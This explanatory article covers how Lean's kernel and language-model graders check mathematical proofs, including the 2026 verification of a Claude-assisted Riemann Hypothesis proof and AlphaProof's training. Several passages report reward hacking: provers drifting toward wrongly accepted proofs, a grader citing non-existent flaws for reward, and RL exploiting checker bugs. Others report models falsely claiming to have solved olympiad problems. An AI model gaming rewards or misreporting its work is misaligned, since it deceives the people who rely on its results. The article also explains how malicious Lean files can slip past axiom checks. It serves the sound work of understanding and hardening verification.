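# Formal proof checkers and language-model graders for mathematical proofs

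## What does checking a proof involve, and who or what can do it?

A mathematical proof is an argument that a statement follows, step by step, from axioms and theorems already proved. Checking a proof means determining whether each step follows from what came before and whether the last step is the statement the author set out to prove. For most of history people did this by reading, but two kinds of software can now do it too. A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in its own formal language. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read a proof in ordinary prose and grade it. Both have become more important since AI systems began to write proofs and developers began to use the verdicts on those proofs to train better systems.

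Mathematicians cannot personally verify every result their work rests on, so they rely on authors they know and journals they trust. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* calls this a "trust bottleneck". Long proofs are the hardest to check. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* reviewed it for four years and ended up 99% sure it was correct, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*.

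### One theorem, two proofs

Take the claim that the square of an odd number is odd. A textbook might prove it like this:

> Let n be odd. Then n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k, so n² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1. This is one more than twice a whole number, so n² is odd.

This is an informal proof, meaning one written in ordinary mathematical prose for a human reader. Nearly every proof in a research journal is informal in this sense, so the word doesn't imply sloppiness. But the reader has to know what "odd" means, expand the square, and notice that 2k² + 2k is a whole number whenever k is. This is easy here, but in a research paper, a step left to the reader may take a specialist a week to work out, and it may turn out to be false.

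A formal proof leaves no such steps, because a program has to be able to check every one. Most AI systems that write formal proofs use a proof assistant called Lean. Its creator, de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, proves the same theorem in a few lines, here with some names and notation changed:

```lean
def IsOdd (n : Nat) : Prop :=
  ∃ k : Nat, n = 2 * k + 1

theorem odd_square (n : Nat) : IsOdd n → IsOdd (n * n) := by
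  intro ⟨k, h⟩
  simp [h, IsOdd]
  exists 2 * k * k + 2 * k
  grind
```

The first two lines define a natural number n as odd if there exists (∃) a natural number k with n = 2k + 1. The line that begins with `theorem` states that if n is odd, then n times n is odd. Everything after `by` is the proof, a list of commands called tactics. `intro` assumes that n is odd and names the resulting number k and equation h, which is n = 2k + 1. `simp` replaces n with 2k + 1 and unfolds the definition, which leaves us to show that (2k + 1)(2k + 1) is twice some number plus one. `exists` supplies that number, which is the same one as in the prose. `grind` finishes the algebra automatically.

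Lean turns these commands into a complete proof in a much sparser language, and a small program at its core, the kernel, checks the result. The 2026 lecture notes *Introduction to Lean* explain that the rest of the software can contain bugs without letting a false theorem through, because whatever it produces still has to pass the kernel. In an example from De Moura, you prove that 3 is odd by giving Lean a k such that 3 = 2k + 1. The kernel accepts k = 1 and rejects k = 2.

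Someone who wants to rely on the Lean proof can therefore skip the last four lines, though she still has to trust the kernel. She also has to read the definition and the statement, because nothing in Lean ties the name `IsOdd` to what mathematicians mean by "odd". If the definition had mistakenly been n = 2 * k, a slightly altered proof would still pass under the same name, but it would prove that squares of even numbers are even. Statement fidelity means that a formal statement has the same meaning as the informal one. De Moura thinks people still have to check this by reading the formal statement.

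This proof starts almost from nothing, but most Lean proofs cite results from Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and proved theorems. *Introduction to Lean* puts its size at about 283,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions in 2026. Mathematicians call writing a statement or proof in a formal language formalization, or autoformalization when an AI system does it. Lean checks only correctness. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich told the Simons Foundation that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, but that mathematicians still have to decide what is interesting.

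### A language model as the reader

A model grader is a language model that reads an informal proof and gives a verdict or a score; some papers call it a verifier or a judge. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at the Chinese company DeepSeek. The grader receives a problem, a proof and a set of marking rules. It lists the faults it finds and then assigns one of three scores: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound overall logic with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a fatal error or a critical gap. For example, a student might argue that squares of odd numbers are odd because 3² = 9, 5² = 25 and 7² = 49 are all odd. Under these rules, the proof should get 0 even though the examples and the conclusion are true, because three examples don't establish the general claim.

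With a language-model grader, the user trusts the model's reading of the proof, much as a university trusts an examiner, and no kernel checks the steps. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes AI models as "fuzzy and statistical" and Lean's checker as "hyper-literal". The grader may even be the same model as the prover, the system that produces the proofs, as it was in the final experiments of Shao and colleagues.

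Any judge can make two kinds of error: a false acceptance, which passes a wrong proof, and a false rejection, which fails a right one. The harm done by a given error rate depends on how many of the proofs submitted are right. Suppose, with invented figures, that a grader passes 5% of wrong proofs and fails 10% of right ones. If half of a prover's proofs are right, then out of 1,000 proofs the grader passes 450 right ones and 25 wrong ones, so a pass is good evidence that a proof is right. If the prover moves to much harder problems and only 1% of its proofs are right, the same grader with the same error rates passes 9 right proofs and about 50 wrong ones out of 1,000, so roughly 85% of the proofs it passes are wrong.

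### A verdict as a reward and as an evaluation

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and score. The model makes a number of attempts at a problem, and some procedure outside it gives each attempt a number, the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely, and the cycle starts again. In symbols, training looks for the parameters θ that achieve

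$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{X\sim D,\ Y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid X)}\big[R(X,Y)\big]$$

where X is a problem from the collection D, Y is a proof that the model π with parameters θ writes for it, R is the reward, and 𝔼 is the average over problems and attempts. Truth appears nowhere in the formula. If R is high for some type of wrong proof, and the model sometimes writes proofs of that type, training will make them more common. Researchers speak of reward hacking when a model raises the reward without doing the task that the reward was meant to measure.

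Training a prover with verdicts on its proofs as rewards can require a great many verdicts. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems for training, and a prover that attempted each one 64 times would need about 1.1 million verdicts for a single pass through the set. The prover also changes in response to the verdicts. Training moves it towards whatever scores well, including proofs that the judge scores well by mistake, so an error rate measured before training may not apply to the proofs it writes later.

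When a proof is checked as an evaluation, the verdict concerns one finished piece of work, and people can spend as much effort on it as it deserves. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about a function closely tied to the prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that over the next day dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools compared its theorem with the statement in Mathlib, and several different checkers went through the proof. No developer could check each of a million attempts this thoroughly.

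The two jobs are harder to separate when a system uses a grader to guide its search for proofs. For their hardest problems, Shao and colleagues started with 64 candidate proofs, graded each one 64 times, rewrote the best, and repeated this for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 gradings. The model's parameters stay fixed, so this isn't training. But the procedure selects proofs for their grades, so a high grade is weaker evidence that a proof is correct than it would be for a proof picked at random. Mathematical experts, whose judgments had not guided the search, then assessed the highest-scoring proofs.

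### Why comparing final answers is not enough

The usual reward for training models in mathematics is much simpler than Lean or a model grader. Developers collect problems with known answers and reward the model when its answer matches. This has worked very well for competitions that ask for a number. Shao and colleagues say that models trained this way went from poor results to near-perfect scores on two American contests, AIME and HMMT, within a year.

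Comparing final answers is not enough to check proofs, as a variant of the earlier theorem shows. Suppose someone is asked what remainder the square of an odd number leaves when divided by 8. If they try 1, 9 and 25, find a remainder of 1 each time, and answer "1", they earn full reward. The answer is right, but three cases don't show that it holds for every odd number. One could prove this by noting that (2k + 1)² = 4k(k + 1) + 1 and that one of k and k + 1 must be even, so 4k(k + 1) is a multiple of 8. Comparing answers cannot show whether someone found this argument or guessed from a few cases.

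Language models have often guessed in this way. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) measured how often solutions to Olympiad problems with a correct final answer were also correct throughout, and concluded that scoring answers alone "grossly" overestimates reasoning ability. Proof by example and trial and error were more common in solutions that included a final answer. On inequality problems, *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) reported failure rates, averaged across models, of 85.0% for logical gaps and 59.7% for generalizing from toy cases. In that study, larger models gave more correct answers but showed no comparable gain in solutions whose steps were also valid.

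These results come from models that newer ones have since surpassed, and the gap may be closing. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites earlier work in which models gave correct answers about 16 percentage points more often than correct reasoning, and another study in which the gap grew with model size. In the paper's own tests, however, the gap shrank for the best and largest models. Even if the gap on such problems disappeared, checking answers would still have a more basic limitation, because many theorems have no answer to compare. For example, "Prove that the square of an odd number is odd" already contains its conclusion. A developer could recast it as a true-or-false question, but then a model could earn the reward half the time by guessing.

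A model's own claim to have solved a problem has also been a poor substitute for checking its argument. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) found that models attempting the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad almost always claimed to have solved the problems. Human contestants usually know when they have failed. Of the more than 1,700 incorrect solutions in *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), only 114 included an admission that the model could not solve the problem, and OpenAI's o3 wrote 109 of those.

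### What to compare in a judge

A checker can accept an incorrect proof or reject a correct one. For a model grader, reducing one of these errors tends to increase the other, since stricter marking usually fails more correct proofs as well as more incorrect ones. Which error does more harm also depends on how the grader is used. In an evaluation, a false acceptance can put a false theorem into circulation, while in training, a false rejection withholds reward from the behaviour the developer wants.

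Coverage is the range of mathematics on which a judge can give a verdict. Comparing answers covers problems that have a short answer. Lean covers whatever someone has managed to express in Lean. A model grader accepts any written proof, but it may not grade the proof well.

The computing time needed to check a proof varies enormously, even for a single checker or grader. Xataka reports that one of the checkers took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads to check the Riemann proof, or about 37 thread-hours. That is very little for a historic theorem, but far too much for every attempt in training. Lean proofs of ordinary length take much less time to check, but a person or program must first write them in Lean. A model grader requires running a large model, perhaps dozens of times per proof.

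These methods of checking also differ in how detailed their feedback is. Matching an answer gives only a yes or no. Lean reports errors and shows what remains to be proved, while a grader can describe suspected mistakes in words. However, Shao and colleagues noticed that a grader rewarded only for its scores could receive full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score and citing flaws that don't exist.

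The remaining property is resistance to being trained against, meaning how little a judge's error rates worsen after a model's long training to satisfy it. De Moura quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that proof assistants must have no exploits, because reinforcement learning is "just so good at finding these backdoors". In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), who wrote one of the checkers run on the Riemann proof, still called the worry theoretical in December 2026. He had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. He also reported that AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and that there was a short spike in bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026.

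## What does Lean check, and how could a wrong proof pass?

Lean's kernel checks an expression called a proof term, which the tactics build. A proof term can be far longer than the tactics, and people rarely read it.

### From tactics to a verdict

Every expression in Lean has a type. The number 3, for instance, has the type `Nat`, for natural number. Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type too, and a proof of the statement as an expression of that type. To check a proof, Lean's kernel works out the proof's type and checks that it matches the theorem's statement.

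The earlier example, the claim that 3 is odd, has a proof short enough to follow in full:

```lean
theorem three_odd : IsOdd 3 := ⟨1, rfl⟩
```

The statement is `IsOdd 3`, and the proof comes after `:=`. The proof is a term written directly, without tactics. `IsOdd 3` unfolds to "there is a k with 3 = 2k + 1", so its proof has two parts, a number k and a proof that 3 = 2k + 1 for that k. Here the first part is 1 and the second is `rfl`, Lean's proof that anything equals itself. The kernel computes 2·1 + 1, gets 3, and accepts `rfl` as a proof that 3 = 3. With k = 2, the kernel would get 5 and reject `rfl`, because `rfl` doesn't prove that 3 = 5.

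A theorem about all odd numbers works the same way, except that its proof term is a function. The proof term for `odd_square` takes any number n and any proof that n is odd, and returns a proof that n times n is odd.

The kernel therefore needs to work out types, compute with expressions, and decide when two expressions count as the same. *Type Checking in Lean 4* also lists checking definitions of inductive types as one of the kernel's jobs. An inductive type defines a collection by the ways of building its members. For example, a natural number is either zero or one more than another natural number. The kernel derives the rule for proofs by induction from the type's definition, and a mistake in the derivation could let someone prove a falsehood. Optional extensions let the kernel work directly on written-out numbers and text, but they add code that a user has to trust.

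Every proof has to pass the kernel, so keeping the kernel small leaves less code where a bug could let a wrong proof through. A small kernel also makes it practical for other programmers to write their own versions from scratch.

A mistake in the kernel could affect every theorem. Lean has a statement called `False`, which should have no proof. Anyone with a proof of `False` could use it to prove any other statement, including both the Riemann Hypothesis and its negation. A flaw that lets the kernel accept a proof of `False` is called a soundness bug.

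### What a clean compile leaves open

A file "compiles" when Lean processes it without errors, but this is weaker evidence of a correct proof than it sounds. In December, Rute (2025) asked in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* how the Lean community should judge a claimed proof of a famous conjecture, especially one from an amateur or an AI system. Niels Voss replied with a history of known flaws, partly from memory.

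The simplest problem is an unfinished proof. An author can write `sorry` in place of any proof, and Lean will give a warning and continue as if the proof were there. This is useful for working on a long argument out of order, but noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a `sorry` left in one lemma lets Lean accept everything built on it. In April 2025, Wang Jingting noticed that some proofs published with DeepSeek-Prover V2, an AI prover, were invalid. The developers had used a version of Lean in which a failed search command could leave a gap without a warning. Voss recalled that a later release had already fixed this by accident.

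An author can also add axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Mathlib uses three:

- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
- `Classical.choice` picks a member from any collection that has one.
- `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat equivalent things as equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same fraction.

A fourth axiom might be harmless, or it might contradict the others. Rute could imagine accepting one that states an important earlier result too hard to verify in Lean, but he thinks every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

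Some proofs use the tactic `native_decide`, which runs a compiled program and trusts its answer. This is fast, but a bug in the compiler can make Lean accept a false theorem. In October 2023 Mario Carneiro, who later wrote an independent checker for Lean, found a way to prove `False` with this tactic without leaving the usual trace in Lean's report of axioms. Voss thinks this may have led to a separate axiom that marks trust in the compiler. When the company Harmonic used the tactic in its 2025 Olympiad proofs, Kim Morrison reviewed each use by hand and concluded that they were fine.

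Compiling a Lean file also runs its author's code. Tactics are programs, and a file can define new ones, so a malicious file can interfere with Lean's record of what has been proved. In September 2023 Jannis Limperg used this to build a proof of `False` that the axiom report did not flag. Some users asked the developers to restrict the features he had used, but this seemed impractical. Sebastian Ullrich suggested running Lean's checks again on the compiled result without rerunning any tactics, and Voss believes this suggestion led to the tool lean4checker. Lean also has a debugging setting, discussed in March 2025, that skips the kernel altogether.

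All of these cases could occur with a kernel that works perfectly, and bugs in the kernel itself seem to be rarer. Carneiro (2024) wrote in *Lean4Lean* that nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel during Lean 3's whole release history. Lean 4 has a worse record. Carneiro found a soundness bug in its kernel in May 2025 while developing his own checker, and the developers patched it. The short spike that Breitner described followed in 2026. Lean 3's clean record is less reassuring than it looks because it dates from before AI systems were good at finding such bugs.

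### Checking the proof outside Lean

The quickest safeguard is the command `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including any `sorry`. According to Voss, it would have exposed the gaps in the DeepSeek proofs. But a hostile file can tamper with the Lean session in which the command runs, which is how Limperg's proof got past it.

A stronger approach, which Voss credits to Carneiro, treats Lean as an untrusted tool for producing proof terms. The user exports the definitions, statements and proof terms as plain data and gives them to a kernel running as a separate program. The export contains no tactics or other code that could run during the check, but added axioms and uses of `sorry` are still visible in it. If someone reads the list of axioms, the remaining dangers are a bug in the separate kernel and a theorem that doesn't mean what it should.

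To guard against a kernel bug, the user can check the same export with several kernels. According to Hindustan Times, this works because a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another. Lean's official kernel is written in C++. Carneiro wrote lean4lean in Lean itself and describes it as the first complete alternative for Lean 4. It could check all of Mathlib and ran 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel. Another checker, nanoda, is written in Rust.

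The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test of these checkers, went live in April 2026, according to the Lean FRO (Focused Research Organization), the non-profit that develops Lean. The arena tests each checker on 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones and 30 corner cases where either verdict is acceptable. A checker can also decline a test, for example because it doesn't support some feature of Lean. Accepting an invalid proof lowers a checker's ranking more than any other mistake.

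A round of the Arena in late 2026 had 36 entries, written in languages including COBOL, Fortran and the typesetting language TeX. The official kernel was right on all 247 tests with an expected verdict. Nine entries accepted at least one invalid proof, and the worst accepted six. Lean4lean accepted no invalid proofs but rejected seven valid ones.

The results also show that different checkers can share a bug, since six entries accepted the same invalid proof. Judging by their names, the six come from four projects, so copied code is probably not the whole explanation. Programmers who implement the same complicated rule may make the same mistake. A second checker is still worth running, but two checkers are more likely to fail together than you would get by multiplying their separate chances of failure. The suite includes only invalid proofs that somebody has already thought of, so a perfect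 score doesn't rule out a new kind of bug.

A developer's claim that a checker is safe needs testing. An AI agent, Claude Code, wrote all of the checker vow-lean-kernel. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes the program as "sound-by-construction" on what it accepts, but the test results on the same page show that it accepted two invalid proofs.

Two other checkers, con-leche and con-ron, have formal proofs of correctness. The Lean and Mathlib communities cited these proofs when they certified the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. According to Mint (2026), they said the two checkers cannot accept an incorrect proof. The Arena results are consistent with this. Each checker rejected 94 of the 97 invalid proofs and declined the other three. Each also declined six of the 150 valid proofs.

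Proofs like these can't remove every assumption. Con-leche is written in Lean, which is also a programming language, so one can prove theorems about the checker's code in Lean itself. But a theorem about source code doesn't cover bugs in the compiler that turns that code into a running program, or faults in the hardware. Con-ron is written in Rust, so a proof about it also needs an accurate account of what the Rust code does.

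Gödel's second incompleteness theorem also limits what can be proved in Lean about a Lean checker, because a consistent system as rich as Lean's logic cannot prove its own consistency. If a checker accepted every valid Lean proof, proving that it never accepts a proof of `False` would also show that Lean's logic is consistent, so this would require an assumption beyond Lean's axioms. A proof about a checker that handles only part of the logic might not need the extra assumption.

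For example, earlier work that Carneiro cites showed that Lean is consistent if ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, is consistent together with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sets so large that ZFC alone cannot prove they exist. Few mathematicians expect these axioms to lead to a contradiction, but their consistency is still an assumption. Mint's account of the guarantee for con-leche and con-ron includes no such conditions.

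### Comparing a submission with a trusted statement

Even a perfect kernel checks only the theorem it is given. A submission could prove something weaker than the conjecture under the conjecture's name. Rute warns that the trick can be as simple as placing contradictory assumptions before the theorem, since anything follows from a contradiction. Nobody can read all of a 17-million-line submission to rule this out.

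The solution is for a trusted person other than the submitter to write the statement in a short file, which Rute calls a challenge file. The file contains the necessary definitions, the theorem, and `sorry` where the proof should go. A program then checks whether the submission proves that same theorem. It has to compare the definitions as well as the theorem's wording, because a submission could keep the name `IsOdd` but change what it means.

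SafeVerify, an early program for checking submitted proofs, may have grown out of a website for machine-checked proofs that people had managed to cheat. In May, Rute (2025) called for an official tool that people could reasonably rely on for AI-generated proofs and proof bounties. If it ever passed a bad proof, he wanted the developers to respond as quickly as they would to a kernel bug. The Lean FRO responded with Comparator. In December 2025, Rute thought it was at best in beta and didn't know whether anyone used it. The Lean FRO dates its launch to June 2026 and describes it as a sandboxed judge that exports proofs and re-checks them independently. Building a submission runs its author's code, and the sandbox limits what that code can do to the rest of the computer.

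Comparator now also checks submissions to Lean FRO's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, where anyone can submit solutions to hard formalization problems. A solution counts if it is correct and passes Comparator's tests, regardless of style or readability.

If the trusted statement is wrong, however, Comparator will check submissions against the wrong statement. In the discussion that Rute opened, Timothy Chow argued that this risk is easier to manage for a well-known open problem than for an obscure lemma in a preprint, where a referee may struggle to tell whether the Lean theorem matches the one in the paper. Elliot Glazer imagined a website where visitors could submit a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and find out whether it was correct or what was wrong with it. He thought that people had already scrutinized Lean's statement of the conjecture thoroughly.

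### The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

Less than a year later, in November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis to submit. He found it with the help of Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and says that the zeta function is zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers with real part 1/2. According to Mint, Alpöge published a four-page note along with the Lean code. Some reports claimed that the work had produced 250,000 pages. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (International Business Times, 2026) notes that this figure was a joke, for which Alpöge apologized.

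Eight days before the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard posted four questions to ask about any proof "verified in Lean". Xataka lists them: whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean.

The statement was already in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it more than a year earlier, so Alpöge could not have tailored it to his proof.

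Clubic's *Claude aide un chercheur à proposer une preuve de l'hypothèse de Riemann* reported that Andrew Sutherland of MIT was among the people who compiled the code. He kept a public log of the tests, which covered all 175,187 modules, the separate files that make up the library. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, a rebuild on a machine with no network connection produced an identical copy of the proof file, which is more than 61.5 billion bytes long. This shows that the file given to the checkers came from the published code.

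Comparator was one of the two tools that addressed Buzzard's third question. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that both tools matched all five of the library's main theorems to the intended statements. The library also proves the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family related to the zeta function. It doesn't cover the wider classes of functions for which mathematicians have made similar conjectures.

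The fourth question, about flaws in Lean, needed the most computing. The main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms, which rules out a hidden `sorry` or a fourth axiom. The official kernel accepted every module separately, but on 22 November it was still checking the complete export. Nanoda and con-leche accepted the complete export, and *Гипотеза Римана* reports that lean4lean also checked all the modules successfully.

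The communities had already published a joint statement on 21 November, which the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, an organization that supports the library, both endorsed. Mint quotes the communities as saying, "We have full confidence that Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is correct." They also named con-ron among the checkers and said that the checks used an inert export to isolate them from any malicious code in the source files.

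Understanding AI concluded that the proof could be wrong only if all of the verification programs had unnoticed bugs. This is nearly right, but the proof could also be wrong because of a flaw in Lean's underlying logic or in the formal statement. The Arena results also show that different checkers can share a bug. But the official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron all rejected every one of the Arena's 97 invalid proofs. If the Riemann proof is wrong, it must exploit something that the Arena's tests miss, in programs that different people wrote in C++, Rust and Lean. Xataka reports that Sutherland put the chance of something being amiss at about zero, which is a judgment rather than a calculated probability, but fits the evidence.

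The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has a slower procedure. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", and International Business Times reports that the institute had not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize. As of December 2026, no journal had published a complete account of the proof for human readers.

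A second claimed proof appeared on the same day as Alpöge's. Alessandro Masullo, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, had spent twelve years on it and used no AI. His draft is about 900 pages long and has no Lean version. Understanding AI reported the following week that mathematicians were still working through it.

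## How is a prover trained on Lean's verdict?

The best-documented case is AlphaProof, a prover that Google DeepMind used on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepMind built it. In outline, AlphaProof attempted millions of Lean statements, Lean checked the attempts, and a neural network trained on the ones that passed.

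### A million problems become 80 million statements

A prover needs many different statements to train on, and people had written far too few in Lean. Hubert and colleagues therefore trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, to translate problems from prose into Lean.

Experts translated about 2,500 problems by hand and wrote out their reasoning for about 50 of them. Gemini used those 50 as a guide to generate reasoning for the other translations, which gave about 7,000 training examples. The translator then translated problems that already had an expert translation. AlphaProof tried to prove that the translator's statement was equivalent to the expert's, and each success became a new training example, until there were about 70,000.

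A bad translation can pass the equivalence test. Any two true theorems are equivalent in Lean's logic, so a strong prover could show equivalence by proving the two statements separately. Hubert and colleagues ran the test with little computing time, which makes this less likely for hard problems.

The finished translator produced about 80 million Lean statements by translating each of about 1 million problems many times. This took about 100,000 TPU days, where a TPU day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day. The main training run took about 80,000 TPU days.

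Many of the translations were wrong. In tests shortly before the 2024 Olympiad, the translator correctly translated 60% of 50 past IMO problems, but only a third of the combinatorics problems. A wrong translation can still be useful for training, because AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them. Suppose the translator drops the word "odd" from the theorem about squares of odd numbers. The new statement, that every square is odd, is false, but a disproof using n = 2 is correct mathematics that the network can learn from. But in an evaluation, a proof of the wrong statement doesn't solve the original problem.

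### Searching one tactic at a time

AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters. It takes in the current state of a Lean proof, meaning the available facts and remaining goals, then suggests tactics to try next and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. Before any reinforcement learning, it trained on about 300 billion tokens (fragments of words) of code and mathematics, and then on about 300,000 examples from Mathlib, each pairing a proof state with the tactic a person used there.

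The network guides a search through a tree of possible proofs. Lean runs each suggested tactic, and the search discards any that cause an error. Every other tactic leads to a new state, where the network makes more suggestions. At a state s, the search follows the tactic a with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)^{1/\tau}\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{N(s,a)+1}$$

Q estimates how close the tactic brings the proof to completion. It equals 0.99^(n−1), where n is the estimated number of steps remaining, so Q is 0.91 when n is 10 and 0.37 when n is 100. The second term favours tactics that the search has rarely tried. N(s,a) is the number of times it has tried tactic a, π is the probability the network assigned to that tactic, and c(s) sets how much exploration matters.

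Hubert and colleagues list τ = 200 in their supplement, which makes π^(1/τ) almost the same for likely and unlikely tactics. The network therefore guides the search mainly through which tactics it suggests and how close to a complete proof it rates the resulting states.

Some tactics split a goal into several subgoals. For instance, the goal "P and Q" can be split into P and Q. The search prioritizes whichever unproved subgoal looks hardest, since the whole attempt fails if any subgoal remains unproved.

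### How the verdict becomes a reward

AlphaProof receives a reward of −1 for every tactic it uses, so a proof with 10 tactics scores −10 and a shorter proof scores better. When a goal splits, only the longest branch counts. If one subgoal takes 3 tactics and the other takes 10, the pair scores −10 instead of −13. This encourages AlphaProof to split a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

Lean's verdict determines which attempts the network learns from. An attempt ends when Lean accepts a proof or disproof, or when the computing budget runs out. The training program discards every failed attempt. The network learns from the successful ones to predict which tactic came next at each point and how many steps remained. AlphaProof's own proofs and disproofs make up 90% of the training data at this stage, and human proofs from Mathlib make up the rest.

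This reward does not favour proofs that people can follow. For example, AlphaProof's solution to one problem about an integral includes a separate case in which there are no real numbers. The case is absurd and easy to dismiss, but Lean accepts a proof that includes it.

Training also required changes to Lean that would be dangerous in a final check. The search needs to set some goals aside while it works on others, so the DeepMind team added a private axiom that fills an unfinished goal, much as `sorry` does. Another private axiom lets AlphaProof switch from proving a statement to disproving it. If this were an ordinary axiom, it would immediately prove `False`. If finished proofs could contain such an axiom, the network could learn to use it instead of finding valid proofs. Hubert and colleagues therefore ran every finished proof or disproof through the standard Lean program and confirmed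 that it used only the three usual axioms.

### When no attempt passes

AlphaProof learns only from successes, so it learns nothing from a problem that it never solves. Researchers call this the sparse-reward problem. If a prover has a one-in-a-thousand chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, there is a 94% chance that 64 attempts will all fail. In that case, the prover learns nothing about the theorem from the computing time spent on them.

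AlphaProof's main training reduces the problem by choosing which statements to attempt. A scheduling program picks a statement and assigns AlphaProof to prove or disprove it, with equal probability. The program gives high priority to statements that AlphaProof has rarely tried or solves only some of the time. Statements that stay unsolved after repeated attempts get a tenth of that priority, and statements that AlphaProof proves every time get a thousandth. Each attempt starts with a budget of 250 search steps, and each recent failure raises the budget by 17%, up to 16,000 steps.

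This works for a large collection of problems, but not for a single problem that is too hard. For such problems, Hubert and colleagues used test-time reinforcement learning, which means training the network further once the problem has been chosen. Gemini writes variants of the problem, such as simpler cases, generalizations and lemmas that might help. A program makes others by changing the assumptions or the conclusion. After up to 15 rounds, each target problem has hundreds of thousands of variants. AlphaProof then trains on the variants and the original together. It can solve some of the variants, so it can learn from them even while it can't solve the original.

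Hubert and colleagues measured the effect on 258 past non-geometry IMO problems and on 189 problems from the Putnam, an American undergraduate contest. The Putnam problems came from PutnamBench, a public collection of Lean statements.

| Computing time per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
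| 50 TPU days of training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU days of training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Hubert and colleagues published these scores in November 2025 but compared them only with provers from April 2025 or earlier, so the comparison doesn't show where the field stood even at that time. The scores are more informative about the effect of computing time. Increasing it a thousandfold, from 12 TPU hours to 500 TPU days, added about 15 percentage points on each set. Even with the largest budget, the prover solved only 20.3% of the IMO combinatorics problems, compared with 75.7% of those in number theory.

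### The 2024 Olympiad

DeepMind froze AlphaProof's main training before the organizers released the 2024 problems. Human experts then wrote the five non-geometry problems in Lean by hand, because the two judges had advised that the system's ability to solve the problems mattered, not its ability to translate them. One of the combinatorics problems was so awkward to state in Lean that the experts hadn't managed it after a day. In a side experiment, DeepMind's automatic translator correctly translated three of the problems, the same three that AlphaProof went on to solve.

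Several of the problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, for example "find all functions such that...". Gemini generated 500 candidate answers for each, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each candidate. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98% of those to Problem 2, but only 7% of those to Problem 6. It then trained on variants for two to three days per problem, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours for all six problems.

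AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including Problem 6, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports a total score of 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers gave each solution full marks, so these proofs passed human judges as well as Lean.

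### Whole proofs and subgoals

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, released in April 2025, writes a whole proof without a tree search over individual tactics. Lean then checks the proof, and the reward is 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.

Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, describe GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common way to train on a reward like this. The model writes a group of proofs of the same theorem, and the training program compares each proof's reward r with the rest of the group:

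$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

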